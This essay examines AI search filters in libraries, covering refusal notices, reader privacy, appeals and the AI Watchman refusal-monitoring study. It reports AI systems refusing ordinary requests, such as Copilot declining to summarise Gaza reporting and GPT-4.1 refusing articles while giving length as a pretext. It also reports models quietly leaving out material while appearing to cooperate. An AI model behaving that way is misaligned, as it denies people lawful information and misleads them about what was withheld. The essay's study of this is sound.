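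Volokh sets aside queries for information that can cause physical harm, such as how to poison people, without saying whether companies should block them. Treating these queries separately is sensible, because a poisoner's victim is harmed even if nobody was offended. But the exception could easily grow. If it covered any text that describes violence, a company could block much of what Volokh wants people to be able to study, including the history of Tulsa.

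Volokh accepts that Microsoft and OpenAI have a legal right to refuse. In 2012 he co-wrote a paper, commissioned by Google, arguing that the First Amendment protects search results. He proposes that consumers and citizens watch for such blocks and become more sceptical of the companies' products. That may work for a baseball fan who gets an error message, but it is little help to someone who isn't told that results are missing.

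### Reading the reader's questions

A query block has to inspect every query, including the harmless ones, but it can discard each one after checking it and keep only a count of those it blocked. However, a company that wants to investigate complaints, improve the filter or identify repeat offenders has a reason to keep the text of queries and perhaps users' names.

Librarians have learned to be wary of such records. Under the FBI's Library Awareness Program, agents visited scientific and technical libraries and asked staff to report on readers who might be working for the Soviet Union. The libraries' material wasn't secret, but the FBI worried about what foreign agents could learn by combining it. The programme became public in 1987, after librarians at Columbia University refused to cooperate. Documents released two years later showed that the FBI had searched its files for 266 people connected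 with the controversy, including librarians who had criticised it.

The episode helps explain why Hauptman still listed reader confidentiality among the most important ethical topics for the 1990s, even though he thought librarians should have been more suspicious of his own request about explosives. A librarian can refuse someone at the desk without writing anything down, whereas an automated filter can produce a list of everyone who asked an alarming question.

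In the earlier example with 10 million queries, police who obtained the broad check's log would have more than 1,000 innocent queries to investigate for every dangerous one. The toxicologist and the novelist might also stop asking if they knew someone could read their searches.

Removing names from search records isn't enough to keep people anonymous. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. New York Times reporters soon identified one of those people, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches.

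AI search adds to the risk because a query may pass from the library to a software vendor, then a cloud provider and a model developer, and each could keep a copy. Age checks create a similar problem by linking searches to an account or a face. A library can reduce these risks by running a simple filter on its own computers and removing account details before it sends a question elsewhere. It should also specify in its contract how long each company keeps the text and who can read it.

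### What should a refusal tell the reader?

El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an article and a report about Israel's use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot refused and mentioned "blocked content" without saying who had blocked it or why. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the material. A user with access to all four could work around the refusal, but an employee or student whose institution provides only Copilot might not be able to.

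A useful notice would name the organisation whose rule stopped the search, the rule's general category, and another way to continue. A library tool could display: "The AI provider's violence filter stopped this search. You can search for the same words in the library catalogue or ask a librarian." If a document filter removes results, the notice can show how many without linking to them.

Such a notice might help a dangerous person rephrase a query, but he would probably try that after any error message, and the notice needn't list the forbidden words. A vague message is more likely to mislead honest readers, who may conclude that nothing exists on their subject. Partial refusals are even harder to notice. Dai and colleagues found that newer models increasingly substitute or leave out material while appearing to cooperate.

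Published rules would let people judge a filter before it blocks their searches. The British Act requires companies to explain how they protect users from illegal content and what automated tools they use, but Ofcom's code says that large search companies "need not publish" their detailed internal policies. It makes sense to keep a list of web addresses for child abuse images secret, since publishing it would help people find them, but much less sense to hide the rules on how a company treats searches about history or medicine. Libraries should ask for those rules before they buy a search system.

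### Appeals and local settings

In Britain, website owners have clearer rights of appeal than readers do. If a search company removes or demotes a site to comply with its duties on illegal content, the site's owner can ask it to reconsider. A reader can complain that the company has neglected free expression, but must first discover that something is missing. Woodhouse notes that Ofcom can't resolve individual complaints, but can use them to judge whether a company is doing enough.

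Appeals are practical only if a filter makes few mistakes. If 1% of the 100,000 people wrongly stopped by the broad check appealed, reviewers would have 1,000 appeals to handle, or about 83 hours of work at five minutes each. At the same rate, the narrow check on weapon instructions, which wrongly stopped 480 queries, would produce about five appeals. A successful appeal should also change the rule for similar queries, because the decision may come too late to help the person who appealed.

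Local settings are faster to change. A hospital could switch off a filter for medical terms, while a primary school kept it on. Any library could set its AI tool to run an ordinary search whenever the model's filter blocks a query. An adult could ask for the filter to be turned off for one session, as the US Supreme Court assumed when it upheld library filters in 2003. Small libraries without technical staff would still depend on the vendor's defaults, so vendors need to test those defaults on real library questions.

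Neither the library nor its vendor should be able to turn off legally required blocking of child abuse images. For lawful material, the library is best placed to decide what to withhold, because it can talk to its readers and they can complain to someone nearby. A school could misuse this control to hide books on gay history, so schools and libraries, too, should publish their rules and have outsiders review them.

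### Can outsiders catch a quiet change?

Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman to check what AI models refuse to repeat. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues. Most of the issues came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 were subjects heavily censored online in China. About every two weeks, AI Watchman prompts each model with "repeat after me" followed by an article, and records whether the model refuses. The results appear on a public website.

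In September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the articles and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. The Chinese model DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English, but about 31% of those on subjects sensitive in China. GPT-5 refused 0.4% of the articles on those subjects. OpenAI's separate moderation filter flagged 2.4% of the articles, usually for violence. One flagged article, about Joe Biden's family, described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter.

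Some refusals had little to do with the subject, or at least the models gave other reasons. GPT-4.1 mentioned length in almost 70% of its refusals. It gave this reason for refusing to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, though it repeated something longer in more than 380 cases.

AI Watchman also detected changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing two articles about abortion, citing "potentially dangerous procedural details" in one. Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion pills that week, but the researchers could only speculate about a connection. GPT-4.1's refusals on the subject rose soon afterwards. It refused "History of abortion" all 100 times the researchers tried it, but never refused an unrelated article about skilled workers. It also refused 75 of 100 requests to repeat an article on anti-abortion movements that it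 hadn't refused in the regular checks.

The evidence of a change on Israel is weaker. GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks, but each topic had only about ten articles, so the rise amounts to four more refusals. If the model had a constant 40% chance of refusing each article, a rise of at least four between two checks would happen by luck about one time in 19. The researchers were watching 421 topics, so they were fairly likely to see some misleading jumps. Testing each article several times would help rule them out.

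AI Watchman doesn't test search, so it could miss a search tool that leaves out an article the model can repeat perfectly. A library could adapt the method by choosing 100 documents it knows are in the index, half of them on sensitive subjects, and searching for each with the same words every week. It would record whether the document appeared, how high it ranked and what any error message said. If the documents on sensitive subjects began to disappear and the others didn't, the library would have good evidence to show the vendor.

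The vendor would have to permit automated testing, which some AI companies' terms of service may forbid. The European rules offer one way around this, since they require large search engines to give approved researchers access to data for studying risks. If a library tests the system with queries it wrote itself instead of studying the vendor's logs, nobody has to keep a record of what readers asked.
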